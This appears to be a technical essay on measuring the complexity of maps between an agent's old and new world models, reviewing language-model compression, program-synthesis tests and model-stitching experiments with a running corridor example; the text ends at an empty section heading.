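In 2023 Delétang and colleagues measured how well language models compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. They cut the data into pieces of 2,048 bytes to fit a model's context. The table shows compressed size as a percentage of original size for Chinchilla, two general-purpose compressors (gzip and LZMA2), and a small network that the researchers trained on the first tenth of the Wikipedia text. Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, was trained mainly on text. Gzip and LZMA2 compressed each gigabyte as a whole.

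| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the model's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| Small network, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

Chinchilla also compressed better than PNG, an image format (58.5%), and FLAC, an audio format (30.3% at best). (The paper's abstract gives 43.4% and 16.4% for Chinchilla on images and speech, which does not match its table of results.) But decoding also requires the model, which takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the message and the model together are 140 times as large as the data. For each amount of data there is a best model size, beyond which extra parameters take up more space than they save.

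When a designer compares two maps under the same model and context, the model's size cancels. The position map's description is 6 bits shorter than the mirror map's, whether or not the designer adds the model's 140 gigabytes to each.

The language model's size does not cancel if different models encode the two maps, or if only one of the two codes uses a language model, as when a designer compares a written formula with a trained layer that has its own parameter penalty. The size also matters if the designer first fine-tunes the model, that is, trains it further on examples of one kind of map. With enough fine-tuning, a map of that kind takes almost no bits to encode, because its description has moved into the weights.

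Claims about the absolute complexity of a map also have to include the model. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the relevant inequality for any computable probability model P:

K(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + K(P), up to a logarithmic term

For the position map, the right-hand side is 8 bits plus the complexity of the language model, which could be billions of bits. The plain text of the formula gives a much tighter bound of 96 bits plus the length of a small interpreter. The 8-bit code length bounds the complexity of the map *given* the language model and the context, not K(φ) itself. Even when the language model's size cancels in a comparison between maps, each code length may exceed the complexity it bounds by an unknown amount, so the ranking can still be wrong.

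### Programs that language models write

Measuring a map's description length this way works only if someone has already written the map down. Language models can also help find maps. A designer could give a language model the recorded pairs and ask for the shortest program that computes the old state from the new one. The designer could then check the program by running it, without having to trust the language model.

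*The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests a closely related skill: given a sequence of numbers, a model must write the shortest program that outputs it. One example sequence is 74 bytes (592 bits) long and consists mostly of regular runs such as 110, 113, 116. Gzip cannot shorten it. A language model with arithmetic coding needs 416 bits, because it assigns low probability to the number that starts each new run. A program that lists the irregular numbers and generates the runs takes 320 bits.

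The test data were a megabyte each of human DNA, Wikipedia text, three encodings of recorded speech, and synthetic sequences. The team made the synthetic sequences by running random programs in a small language of their own. Most sequences were up to 128 bytes long. A program counted as correct only if it reproduced its sequence exactly. Besides general-purpose models, the team tested SeqCoder, which they had trained on a million pairs of synthetic programs and sequences.

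| Model | Correct on 8-bit speech | Correct on DNA | Correct on text | Correct on synthetic data | Length of correct synthetic programs (gzip = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 15.0% | 24.8% | 6.5% | 33.3% | 2.18 |
| GPT-4o | 36.4% | 50.3% | 54.2% | 44.7% | 1.65 |
| SeqCoder-8B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.5% | 0.56 |

The last column divides the length of a correct program by the length of the gzipped sequence. The general-purpose models' programs were longer than gzip's output on every kind of data. Yoran and colleagues inspected samples of correct programs and found that, for natural data, over 95% on average wrote out the input without compressing it, compared with 20% for synthetic data. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model that reasons before it answers, was correct about as often as GPT-4o (57.2% against 56.5% on average).

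These models date from 2024, so their scores don't measure what current models can do. But SeqCoder found short programs for the kind of sequence it was trained on and almost none for natural data, which are probably closer to what a neural world model computes. A model trained to write bridges could fail in the same way.

The test is stricter about errors than a bridge requires. A program that gets 126 of 128 numbers right scores zero, whereas a two-part code can keep an imperfect map and add the bits needed to correct it. The literal table from the corridor corresponds to writing out the input.

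Models that reason before answering are also harder to use for measuring description length. The probability of a map's text is then an average over all the trains of thought the model might have had, and a few rare ones can dominate it. Pass proposes to sample one train of thought, stop it after t tokens, and add the number of bits needed to encode the text at that point to the logarithm of a penalty for the t tokens. He takes the lowest total over all values of t, repeats this for many samples, and reports the median. If the penalty equals the number of tokens, 1,000 tokens of thinking add about 10 bits. A map that needs 14 bits without thinking and 2 bits after 1,000 tokens would then have a total of about 12 bits.

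Pass designed the measure to value prompts, and it has two drawbacks for comparing maps. A model that works out a map while thinking can then copy it using almost no extra bits, so the measure assigns little more than 10 bits to any map that the model usually reaches within 1,000 tokens, however long the map's text is. The total also stops being the length of a message that Bob could decode, unless he has the same train of thought.

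### One map in many notations

The ideal length L(φ) belongs to a function, but a language model assigns a length to a text, and each function can be written as infinitely many texts. For example, the mirror map can be written without brackets as `7-4*b2-2*b1-b0`, which computes the same thing in 14 characters instead of 16. This reduces its length as plain text from 128 bits to 112 and halves the gap between it and the shorter position map. A designer who measures only the first version of each map may be comparing how well the maps are written rather than how simple they are.

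One remedy is to add up the probabilities of all known versions. If the mirror map takes 14 bits with brackets and, say, 13 without, the combined probability gives 12.4 bits. This imitates algorithmic probability, which *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) defines as the sum of 2^−|p| over every program p that produces a given output. For a universal machine, the sum makes little difference, by the coding theorem. No such theorem covers a language model, so a function with thousands of acceptable versions could have a much higher total probability than any one of them suggests. Checking that two formulas agree is easy in the corridor, which has only 64 states, but no algorithm can decide this for programs in general.

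The notation can matter more than the choice of map. Yoran and colleagues measured one set of SeqCoder programs in two ways. The programs were 5.26 times as long as the data they produced when saved as plain text, but only 0.59 times as long after gzip, a saving of 41%. The format of the data has a similar effect. When the same team used a language model to compress Wikipedia text directly, they gave it the characters as decimal numbers and compressed the text to 46.3% of its original size. Delétang and colleagues gave similar text as ordinary characters to a model of comparable size and compressed it to 11.3%. Yoran and colleagues attribute the gap to the format, although the models also differed.

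The way text is divided into tokens also affects its compressed length. Delétang and colleagues trained networks on the same text with different sets of tokens. A network with 38 million parameters compressed text to 6.4% of its original size when each token was a single character, and to 9.0% with a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens. A network with 200,000 parameters did better with the larger vocabulary, compressing text to 19.3%, compared with 22.9% for single characters.

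The prompt can reverse a ranking. Suppose the context for the corridor includes an unrelated formula that begins with `7-(`. Language models tend to continue patterns in their context, so the probability of `7` as the first token might rise from 1/64 to 1/2, that of `-(` might rise from 1/8 to 1/2, and that of `4` as the first token might fall from 1/8 to 1/64. With these figures, which are also invented, the mirror map takes 7 bits to encode and the position map takes 11.

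Pass's measure of a prompt's value makes this influence visible. For a text z and a prompt p, the value is

log₂ [P(z | p) / P(z)]

which is the number of bits that the prompt saves. The stray formula is worth 7 bits to the mirror map and −3 to the position map. A designer could compute the value of each part of the context for every candidate, and distrust a ranking that depends on a part with no bearing on the world models.

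Pass also describes how padding distorts such values. If someone appends a random string to a proof and then supplies that string in the prompt, the prompt appears very valuable, although it contributed nothing to the mathematics. He prefers to score a canonical form of the result instead of the exact text produced. This is practical for formulas over a few bits, because software can put them in a standard form and rename the variables. Where no standard form exists, he suggests having a language model reword the text and checking whether the value remains, but he leaves testing this to future work.

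Renaming would also show that the preference for the position map over the report map comes from the names and labels. If the designer removes the labels from the description and averages the description length over all ways of assigning neutral names to the six bits, the two maps tie again, as they did under plain text.

### Familiar text is cheap

A language model gives high probability to text that resembles its training data, whether or not the text follows a simple rule. For example, no simple rule produces the order of the letters on an English keyboard, and picking out an arbitrary order from the 26! possible ones takes about 88 bits. But keyboard order appears so often in print that a language model can probably encode it in a few bits. If two world models number the same 26 rooms differently, a map between them that happens to follow keyboard order would therefore look far simpler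 than other arbitrary reorderings.

Delétang and colleagues' results show the opposite error. Their small network, trained only on Wikipedia, compressed text better than LZMA2 did but more than doubled the size of images. LZMA2 reduced the images to 57.9% of their original size, so they contained regularities, but these were unfamiliar to the network. Chinchilla did much better on images without training on them, which suggests that larger models depend less on familiarity. The tests don't show how far this extends to the states of a world model.

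Familiarity could sometimes help, because a model trained on human text may favour maps onto concepts that people use. People write more about where things are than about arbitrary functions of sensor bits, but they also write a great deal about what cameras show. The model's preference is a guess about what the designer meant, and a designer who relies on it should not present it as a measurement of complexity.

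### Maps with a million weights

A map between neural world models may be a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, whose million weights take up 16 million bits at 16 bits each. When Delétang and colleagues compressed the weights of one of their own networks, which had 38 million parameters, gzip reduced them only to 92.2% of their original size and LZMA2 to 89.1%. At the LZMA2 rate, the matrix would still take up over 14 million bits. Writing the weights as decimal numbers for a language model to compress is unlikely to help much, because most of the digits look random.

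The matrix can be written briefly only if someone finds its regularity. A matrix that copies each number unchanged takes a few words of code. If the new network stores the same numbers after a random rotation, the map that undoes the rotation has 499,500 free parameters and no visible pattern, even though the two models represent the same things. Even if a short program generated the rotation, a compressor would not find that program, just as it does not find the seed used to generate a network's initial weights.

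Dingle, Batlle and Owhadi (2022), in *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior*, make the same point about encryption. Most compression algorithms will treat a simple pattern as incompressible once it has been encrypted with a pseudo-random number. They consider this possible in theory but say it has not spoiled their predictions in practice. They used compressed length to predict how often each of 17 shapes occurs among RNA molecules, and the predictions correlated with the true frequencies at 0.74. But they chose a notation that makes the structure of RNA shapes explicit, with nested brackets for nested stems, and a network's hidden units don't come in such a notation.

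A language model is therefore better suited to estimating the description length of maps between a few named features than of maps between raw activations. Codes made for weights, such as variational codes, can encode the matrix for a map between raw activations without writing it as text.

### Descriptions of limited length

Describing a map in plain language is another way to avoid writing out a matrix. *Interpretable Measures of Conceptual Similarity by Complexity-Constrained Descriptive Auto-Encoding* (Achille, Ver Steeg and colleagues, 2024) uses plain-language descriptions to measure how similar two images are, with copyright disputes in mind. A description h is an English sentence, and its length is −log₂ p(h) under a language model. A second model measures how well the sentence fits an image x by −log₂ p(x | h), where a lower value means a better fit. For each image, the method searches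 for the best-fitting sentence of length at most C. The distance between the images at C is how much worse the fit gets, on average, when the two descriptions are swapped.

One example compares a photograph of a red Fiat 500 with one of a Ferrari. At low limits on description length, a phrase such as "Italian car brand" fits both equally well, so the distance between them is zero. At a limit of C = 36, the best descriptions are "Red Fiat 500 car" and "A Ferrari", which no longer fit both images. Two images are more similar if it takes more detail for their descriptions to diverge. Searching all sentences would take too long, so the method samples a few dozen and weights each one.

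Achille and colleagues limit the length because, they argue, random detail dominates compression distances such as the normalized information distance. For example, if a drawing takes 10,000 bits to describe and the grain in each of two photographs of it takes another million, each photograph leaves a million of the other's 1,010,000 bits unexplained. The distance is therefore 0.99, and the photographs appear to have almost nothing in common.

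Comparing the two-part code lengths of two maps reduces this problem, because noise that neither map predicts cancels in the difference. But both world models may have recorded the same fine detail, and a map can shorten its code by predicting it. Suppose the utility depends on one binary feature of the old state, such as whether a diamond is present, and the state also contains 1,000 numbers that describe surface texture. Over 1,000 recorded pairs, a map that loses the diamond feature needs at most about 1,000 bits of corrections. If it also predicts each texture number 0.1 bits better than its rival, it saves 100,000 bits, so the two-part code selects it.

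A limit on the length of the map may correct this. The idea goes back to Kolmogorov's structure function, which records how well the best description of each length fits. Regularities usually improve the fit quickly, so a short description has room for little else. Achille and colleagues found that their distance agreed better with human judgement when they kept the length limit C small. For a bridge, though, a limit helps only if predicting the texture takes a long map, because a short rule that copies all the texture would score best at every limit.

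The limit also fails for some description languages. Achille and colleagues prove that if the descriptions are expressive enough, all images have the same structure and the distance between any two is zero. This happens because "search for the best description of this image and use it" then counts as a short description that fits every image equally well. A language for maps can fail similarly. A program that searches for a good code for the old states can have a total length close to the best without containing any fixed map for transferring the utility. Designers must therefore restrict the language, and Achille and colleagues accept that no restriction is uniquely correct.

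Their test results support describing images in words more than they support measuring description length with an independent language model. On image pairs that people had rated for similarity, the method reached a rank correlation with the ratings of 81.4, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. CLIP, a widely used model trained to match images with captions, reached 72.1, and an earlier method based on sampled text reached 81.5. But in these tests the team calculated a description's length from the probabilities that the captioning model gave it for the two images, because this scored better on large benchmarks. They kept the independent language model's lengths for illustrations, where they found the results easier to interpret.

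The prompt matters more here than in measuring a formula's description length, and Achille and colleagues consider this an advantage. They compare a photograph of Notre-Dame, a pointillist painting of Notre-Dame and a pointillist painting of a boat on the Seine. The two images of Notre-Dame are closer to each other with the prompt "Describe the content of the image", and the two paintings are closer with "Describe the style of the image". A designer could steer the choice of a bridge in the same way. A model asked to describe where the agent is would favour the position map, and a model asked to describe what the camera shows would favour the report map. The designer would have to know before writing the prompt that the agent's position can differ from what the camera shows.

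## Linear and affine stitching layers as candidate maps

A designer can skip the text and directly fit the weights of a map between raw activations. An *affine* map multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector; without the constant it is *linear*. Researchers train such maps, called stitching layers, between pairs of neural networks to find out whether the two represent their inputs in similar ways. A stitching layer between two world models is also a candidate for the map between them.

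### How to stitch two networks

Take two trained networks, f and g, and freeze their weights. Cut each one between two layers, so that f consists of an earlier part f₁ and a later part f₂, and g of g₁ and g₂. Leave out f₂ and g₁, and put a small trainable layer T in the gap. For an input x, the stitched network computes

g₂(T(f₁(x)))

The layer is usually affine, T(h) = Mh + k, where h is the vector of activations that f₁ produces. T applies the same matrix at every grid point in an image network that keeps a grid of activations, and to every token in a transformer. Training changes only M and k. The usual score is the stitched network's accuracy on g's task divided by g's accuracy.

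A bridge maps new states to old ones, so f (the sender) is the new world model and g (the receiver) is the old one. The new model's earlier layers turn an observation into a new state, T maps that to an old state, and the old model's later layers process the result. The utility function would take the output of T as its input.

There are two main ways to train T, which Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compare in detail. *Task-loss matching* trains the stitched network to give the right answer y:

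minimise the average of loss( g₂(T(f₁(x))), y )

*Direct matching* ignores the task and trains T to reproduce the receiver's own activations:

minimise the average of ‖T(f₁(x)) − g₁(x)‖²

Direct matching is ordinary least squares, so it has an exact solution. The rows of a matrix A are the sender's activations for K inputs, with an extra column of ones for the constant, and the rows of B are the receiver's activations for the same inputs. The best weights are A⁺B, where A⁺ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse of A. If several maps fit equally well, this formula gives the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

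Direct matching needs paired data, because both networks have to process the same inputs. Task-loss matching never runs g₁, so it doesn't need recorded old states, but it does need a task that g₂ can perform and the correct answers for the inputs that f₁ receives. For world models, the task could be predicting the next observation. Without pairs or a shared task, nothing determines which old state T should output.

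The two objectives minimise the code lengths of different messages. If Alice encodes her corrections with a normal distribution of fixed width, their code length grows in proportion to the squared error, so direct matching minimises the second term of the two-part code. Task-loss matching usually minimises cross-entropy, which is the number of bits needed to encode the answers y. That message does not contain the old states. Neither objective includes the bits needed to encode the weights of T.

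All three corridor maps are affine in the six bits of the new state. The position map, for example, has weights 4, 2 and 1 on b2, b1 and b0. While the camera is right, the c bits equal the b bits in every recorded pair, so a map fits perfectly whenever its weights on b2 and c2 add up to 4, those on b1 and c1 to 2, and those on b0 and c0 to 1. Least squares with the pseudoinverse divides each weight evenly:

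`2*b2+b1+0.5*b0+2*c2+c1+0.5*c0`

This is the average of the position map and the report map. If the agent stands in cell 0 and the camera reports 7, the output is 3.5, which is not a cell, so the utility function assigns no number to it.

### Why affine maps became standard

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015 to study whether image networks learn equivalent representations. In 2021, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak stitched networks of identical architecture at corresponding layers, and Csiszárik and colleagues proposed stitching as a general way to measure functional similarity, meaning whether one network can use another's representation. According to Balogh and Jelasity, both groups found that networks trained on the same task under different settings can be stitched with little loss of accuracy. Bansal and colleagues connected this result with the idea that all successful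 networks learn roughly the same internal representations.

Affine maps became the consensus because they can absorb superficial differences, such as rotated activations or reordered units, without adding much computing power. A powerful non-linear layer might solve the task by itself, whatever representation it receives. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, checked for this by stitching networks with random, untrained weights. If a stitch that involves an untrained network reaches high accuracy, the stitching layer is solving too much of the task itself. Accuracy was mostly low. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) also proposes stitching from a randomly initialised network to measure unwanted learning. It argues that a stitched network's error can be bounded by how well the two representations agree on which inputs are alike. This bound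 applies to task performance, which is a poor guide to whether a stitch preserves meaning.

### High accuracy between layers that do different work

Hernandez and colleagues trained all 16 versions of a small image network (a ResNet with 10 to 18 layers) on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each of the 256 ordered pairs of networks, they stitched every layer of the first into every layer of the second. A layer could be stitched with high accuracy, often near 90%, into any receiver layer that came earlier in proportion to the network's length. They had expected each layer to match only one or two counterparts at a similar depth. The result is surprising because a late layer can replace an early one, even though early layers of an image network usually hold general visual detail and late ones mostly the class.

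They considered two explanations. The late layers might keep more detail than people assume, or T might produce activations that differ from those the receiver normally gets but still lead to the right class. To test the second explanation, they compared T's outputs with the receiver's own activations, and used directly matched stitches to see how small the error could be. The task-trained stitches were usually further off, but not by the many orders of magnitude the team had predicted, so it left the question open.

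Balogh and Jelasity tested the same explanation with a stricter method. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti) on CIFAR-10 from different starting points. For each layer, they looked for the most similar layer in the same network or in another network of the same architecture. A sensible measure should pick the layer itself in the first case and the layer at the same depth in the second. The table shows how often this happened. *Linear CKA* is a standard similarity measure that fits no map and compares which inputs have similar representations in each layer. The last row follows from the number of layers, 8 in the ResNet and 12 in the transformer.

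| Measure | Same network, ResNet | Same network, ViT | Twin network, ResNet | Twin network, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching, accuracy | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, remaining error | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

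Under task-loss matching, a layer often appears more similar to some other layer than to itself. This is odd because training started from the directly matched map, which is the identity when a layer is stitched to itself. Training then moved T away from this perfect translation for a small gain in accuracy.

Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each receiver layer to distinguish the layer's normal activations on CIFAR-10 images from its activations on unrelated images. With task-trained stitches, the detectors could in most cases completely separate T's outputs from the receiver's own activations, even though the stitched networks were nearly always accurate. With directly matched stitches, the outputs looked abnormal only when accuracy was low.

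For a bridge, this means that task-loss matching can succeed by sending the old model activations that it never produces itself. A utility function read from such activations has no established meaning, because nobody defined or tested its values there. The evidence comes from image classifiers, but the corridor shows how the same thing could happen in a world model. Suppose the later layers of the old network use the position only to predict whether a lamp over cells 4 to 7 is visible, and do so by checking whether the number exceeds 3.5. Task-loss matching could then produce the map

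`80*b2-40`

which gives 40 in the right half of the corridor and −40 in the left. Every lamp prediction is correct. But the old network's positions run from 0 to 7, so a utility table for the eight cells has no entry for 40. If the designer had stored the utility as a formula, say position divided by 7, every cell in the right half would get a utility of 5.7, and the agent would have no reason to walk from cell 4 to cell 7.

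Balogh and Jelasity still consider task-loss matching useful for showing that two representations are *not* functionally similar. If a stitch fails even with this much freedom, a faithful translation is unlikely to exist in the same family of maps. (A failure can also mean that training did not find a map that exists.)

Direct matching is the better default for a bridge, but its squared error weights all directions of the receiver's activations equally, including those that the receiver's later layers don't use. In experiments by Hernandez and colleagues, directly matched stitches had low task accuracy even after 30 rounds of training, while the task-trained ones were trained for only four. They suggest that only a few directions matter for the task and that direct matching has no information about which ones. The two-part code has the same weakness, as in the earlier example of the diamond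 and the surface texture.

Balogh and Jelasity's results are more favourable. In further tests on three image datasets, they removed information from a layer step by step and checked whether the accuracy of directly matched stitches fell together with that of a simple classifier trained on the same layer. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the two accuracies was 0.67 to 0.81. This was higher than for any of the three standard similarity measures they tested in two of the six combinations of dataset and network type, but at least one of those measures did better in the other four. In the transformers, though, neither version of direct matching reliably found the corresponding layer in a twin network (see table).

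### Networks that use different cues

A stitch can also join networks that have learned different things. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one network to classify handwritten digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, another to classify the background colour in the same kind of image, and a third on plain coloured patches only. They then trained stitches on images in which each digit had its own background colour, such as red for 0 and green for 1. Every sender, including the one trained without digits, could be stitched into the digit network at every layer, and the result was more accurate than the digit network alone.

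Some information about shape might still have passed through a network trained on colour. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues removed the digits from the stitching data as well. They stitched the colour-patch network into a network trained on grey digits, using only coloured patches, and counted an answer as correct if the receiver classified the patch as the digit assigned to its colour. Accuracy was 100% at every layer, compared with 99% for the receiver on its own digits. They then replaced the sender with ten random vectors, one for each class, with some noise around each, and the stitches again worked perfectly.

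With larger networks (ResNet-50), the results were similar but less uniform. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and Stylized ImageNet is a version in which local texture no longer indicates the class, so a network has to use shape. The birdsong network classifies recordings of ten kinds of bird from their spectrograms, and its sender was given photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The table gives accuracy at four of the six depths the team tried.

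| Sender and receiver | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 5 | Before the classifier | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random clusters into ImageNet | 4.8% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet into birdsong | 15.4% | 25.0% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet into Stylized ImageNet | 58.4% | 61.5% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylized ImageNet into ImageNet | 10.6% | 17.6% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |

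The last column gives the receiver's accuracy on its own task, or on ordinary ImageNet for the Stylized ImageNet receiver. These are single runs without tuning, and Smith and colleagues base their claims on the controlled digit experiments. The last row shows that some stitches fail. Smith and colleagues suggest that success depends mainly on how well the sender's activations are already grouped by class, because T then only has to move each group to a place where the receiver gives the desired answer. When they added more noise to the random clusters, so that the groups overlapped, stitching accuracy fell.

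In one of their experiments, the stitch came close to being a wrong bridge. They cut a digit network and stitched it back together, training the stitch with every label shifted by one, so that a picture of a 0 should come out as 1. Stitching succeeded, especially in the later layers, even though the sender and the receiver were the same network and the identity map would have been a perfect translation. In the corridor, a bridge like this would give an agent in cell 6 the utility of cell 7. High accuracy would not reveal the error, because the labels themselves would be wrong.

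In another experiment, Smith and colleagues used direct matching where no genuine pairs existed. They took two autoencoders, which compress an input with an encoder and reconstruct it with a decoder. One was trained on pictures of clothes and the other on digits. They paired each item of clothing with a digit by minimising the total distance between the two sets of compressed vectors, then trained a stitch to reproduce the digit's vector from the clothing's. Given a picture of clothing, the stitched autoencoder drew something that looked like a digit. The outputs seemed normal for the receiver, even though no digit is the right translation of a coat. A check for abnormal activations, like the one Balogh and Jelasity used, can detect a map such as `80*b2-40` but not the mirror map, because the mirror map always gives a genuine cell.

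### A repair that tests what the networks ignore

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) traces these failures to the choice of training inputs. Ordinary inputs show that T works when both networks have their usual cues, but not whether the receiver distinguishes inputs that the sender treats as the same.

Their repair changes the inputs T trains on. For each training image x, they start from random noise and adjust it over 200 steps into an image x′ that gives nearly the same sender activations as x. x′ may look nothing like x to a person, and the receiver may respond to it differently. They then train T on the new images, with the receiver's response to x′ as the target, and test the stitched network on ordinary images. If the receiver ignores the same differences as the sender, it responds to x′ as it does to x,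 and the stitch works as before. If not, T learns the wrong targets and the stitched network does badly on the test.

The main experiments used ResNet-18 networks and CIFAR-10. One sender was trained on images with a few added pixels whose colour indicated the class, and it performed little better than chance without those pixels. Under ordinary stitching, this sender appeared highly compatible in the deep layers with a network trained on normal images. This happened with both task-loss matching and direct matching, so using the receiver's own activations as targets did not prevent the error. With the repair, agreement between the stitched network and the receiver soon fell to chance, while a second network trained on normal images kept much more of its agreement.

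The team also added informative pixels that neither network had seen in training. Ordinary stitches learned to rely on them, and the repair reduced this reliance greatly, often to almost nothing. But the repair does not work if T trains on the correct labels, because the labels stay the same when x′ replaces x. T must instead train on targets from the receiver, such as its activations or predicted probabilities.

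Athanasiadis and colleagues also tried a compromise between the two main objectives, which matches the receiver's activations at the stitch and at several later layers. No objective was best throughout. Direct matching best prevented reliance on unseen cues in the small vision transformer, while matching the receiver's predictions generally gave the highest agreement in transformers. In a larger transformer, however, matching predictions failed the basic test of recovering the identity map when the team stitched a network to itself. They restrict their conclusions to image classifiers and note that there is no independent measure of true functional similarity to check against.

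A designer could use the repair to detect that the new world model has lost a distinction present in the old one, but the repair does not determine which of two available features the bridge should use. In the corridor, the new model stores both the b and c bits, so any artificial input that reproduces a recorded new state reproduces all six bits. The position map and the report map therefore remain tied, because they still give the same output on every training input, whatever the old model's response.

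### Moving features between language models

Work on language models is closer to how a bridge would be used, because it carries specific read-outs from one model to another. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) trained affine maps between smaller and larger models of the same family. They used direct matching in both directions at once, with a penalty whenever translating there and back did not return the original activations. Like de Blanc's use of a return map, this penalty does not rule out relabellings, so only the direct-matching terms tie the map to particular states.

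If the larger model is the new one, the relevant test feeds its activations into the later layers of the smaller model. The table gives the average loss per token of text and the increase in bits.

| New model into old model | Old model alone | Stitched | Extra bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M into Pythia 70M | 3.60 | 4.21 | 0.88 |
| GPT-2 medium into GPT-2 small | 3.07 | 3.35 | 0.40 |
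| Gemma 2 9B into Gemma 2 2B | 2.52 | 2.73 | 0.30 |

In each case the stitched model predicts text worse than the smaller model alone, even though its earlier layers come from a better model. Stitching in the other direction increases loss more, to 11% to 39% above the larger model's own. Translating from the small model to the large one and back increases loss by less than 1%.

In the experiment most relevant to a bridge, Chen and colleagues trained probes (simple classifiers) on the activations of Pythia 70M. They then mapped the activations of Pythia 160M into the smaller model's activation space and applied the probes without further training. The probes' average accuracy over eight datasets was similar to that of probes trained directly on the larger model. A designer would use a bridge in the same way, with the smaller model as the old one and a utility function in place of the probe.

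Other features transferred less evenly. Chen and colleagues also transferred *steering vectors*, directions that change a model's behaviour when added to its activations. Vectors that make Gemma answer in a particular language worked well after transfer for some languages and hardly at all for others, with better results for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions did worse. Among features found by sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations down into many separate features), those for sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while those for meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. A good average fit is therefore weak evidence that a map preserves the one concept a utility function depends on.

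Other studies report similar transfers. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) uses a linear map to move steering vectors from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 to the 8B version, and finds similar effects in most cases. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) steers larger models with vectors from smaller ones. In its test on Gemma, mapping a list of sparse-autoencoder features worked better than mapping the raw activations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits a rotation on one set of concepts and applies it to others, with controls that include a random direction and a rotation fitted to shuffled pairs. The shuffled control would also suit a bridge, where it would test whether matching the states correctly helps the map carry the utility function.

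Chen and colleagues trained maps only between models of the same family, which share a tokenizer and training data. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested models with 8 to 12 billion parameters from three families, LLaMA 3.1, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3. They fitted affine maps on 12,800 neutral texts without labels for the concepts they later tested, so the maps could not adapt to those concepts.

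They distinguish two rules for moving a direction. A steering vector goes forward through the map from its own model to the other. A probe has to go through the transpose of the map that runs the opposite way. The second rule is the one that applies to a bridge. If the old utility is a weighted sum of activations, U(z) = w·z, and the bridge is T(h) = Mh + k, then

U(T(h)) = w·(Mh + k) = (Mᵀw)·h + w·k

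So the new model's utility is again a weighted sum, with weights Mᵀw and a constant added.

For truthfulness and sentiment, transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probes. Transferred steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of their effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of the 12 combinations of models and concept. Nine of the twelve were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had fixed in advance, so they describe the difference as a tendency. They also found that the direction that best detects a concept is usually not the one that best changes it. A probe can do well by using something merely correlated with the concept, as the report map does with the camera.

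The percentages understate the loss for probes. In its own model, a typical probe scores a text with the concept above a text without it about 97% of the time. After transfer, that figure would be 88% to 93%, so the error rate would rise from about 3% to between 7% and 12%. An agent that searches for high-utility states would also tend to find the states that the transferred read-out overrates.

The maps themselves explained 48% to 70% of the variance in the other model's activations on held-out neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. If the same happens with world models, a map fitted to whatever the agent happened to record could be least accurate in the situations that the agent's utility function is about, and the designer would need to collect pairs in those situations deliberately.

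## What a stitching layer costs in parameters, rank and bits

The objectives used to train a stitching layer don't include the bits Alice needs to send its weights. The simplest way to count these bits is to assign a fixed number to each parameter, such as the 16 that many networks use to store a weight. An affine map from the corridor's six bits to a position has six weights and a constant, so sending it takes 7 × 16 = 112 bits.

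### Half a logarithm per parameter

Sixteen bits may be more precision than the data justify. An estimate from n data points has a random error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and digits finer than this error are noise. If Alice divides the range of a parameter into steps of about that size, there are roughly √n steps, and naming one of them takes log₂ √n bits. For a map with d parameters, the classical rule is therefore

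L(φ) ≈ (d/2) · log₂ n

This comes to about 5 bits per parameter for 1,000 recorded pairs and 10 bits for a million. The corridor map would take 35 bits after 1,000 pairs. Coarser steps would lengthen the corrections by more than they shorten the description of the map, and finer steps would lengthen that description without shortening the corrections much.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) sets out conditions under which the rule holds, then relaxes some of them. The data points are independent draws from one distribution, which the model can represent exactly. Different parameter values always give different predictions. The Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the predictions respond to small changes in the parameters, is never singular, so a small change in any direction affects the predictions. The rule omits terms that stop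 growing as n grows, and these can matter for a short map.

An agent's record easily breaks these conditions. The agent moves at most one cell per step, so 1,000 consecutive pairs contain less information than 1,000 independent ones. As long as the camera is right, the data also determine only four quantities, which are three sums of weights and the constant. The rule's penalty still counts seven parameters.

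### One price for a whole family

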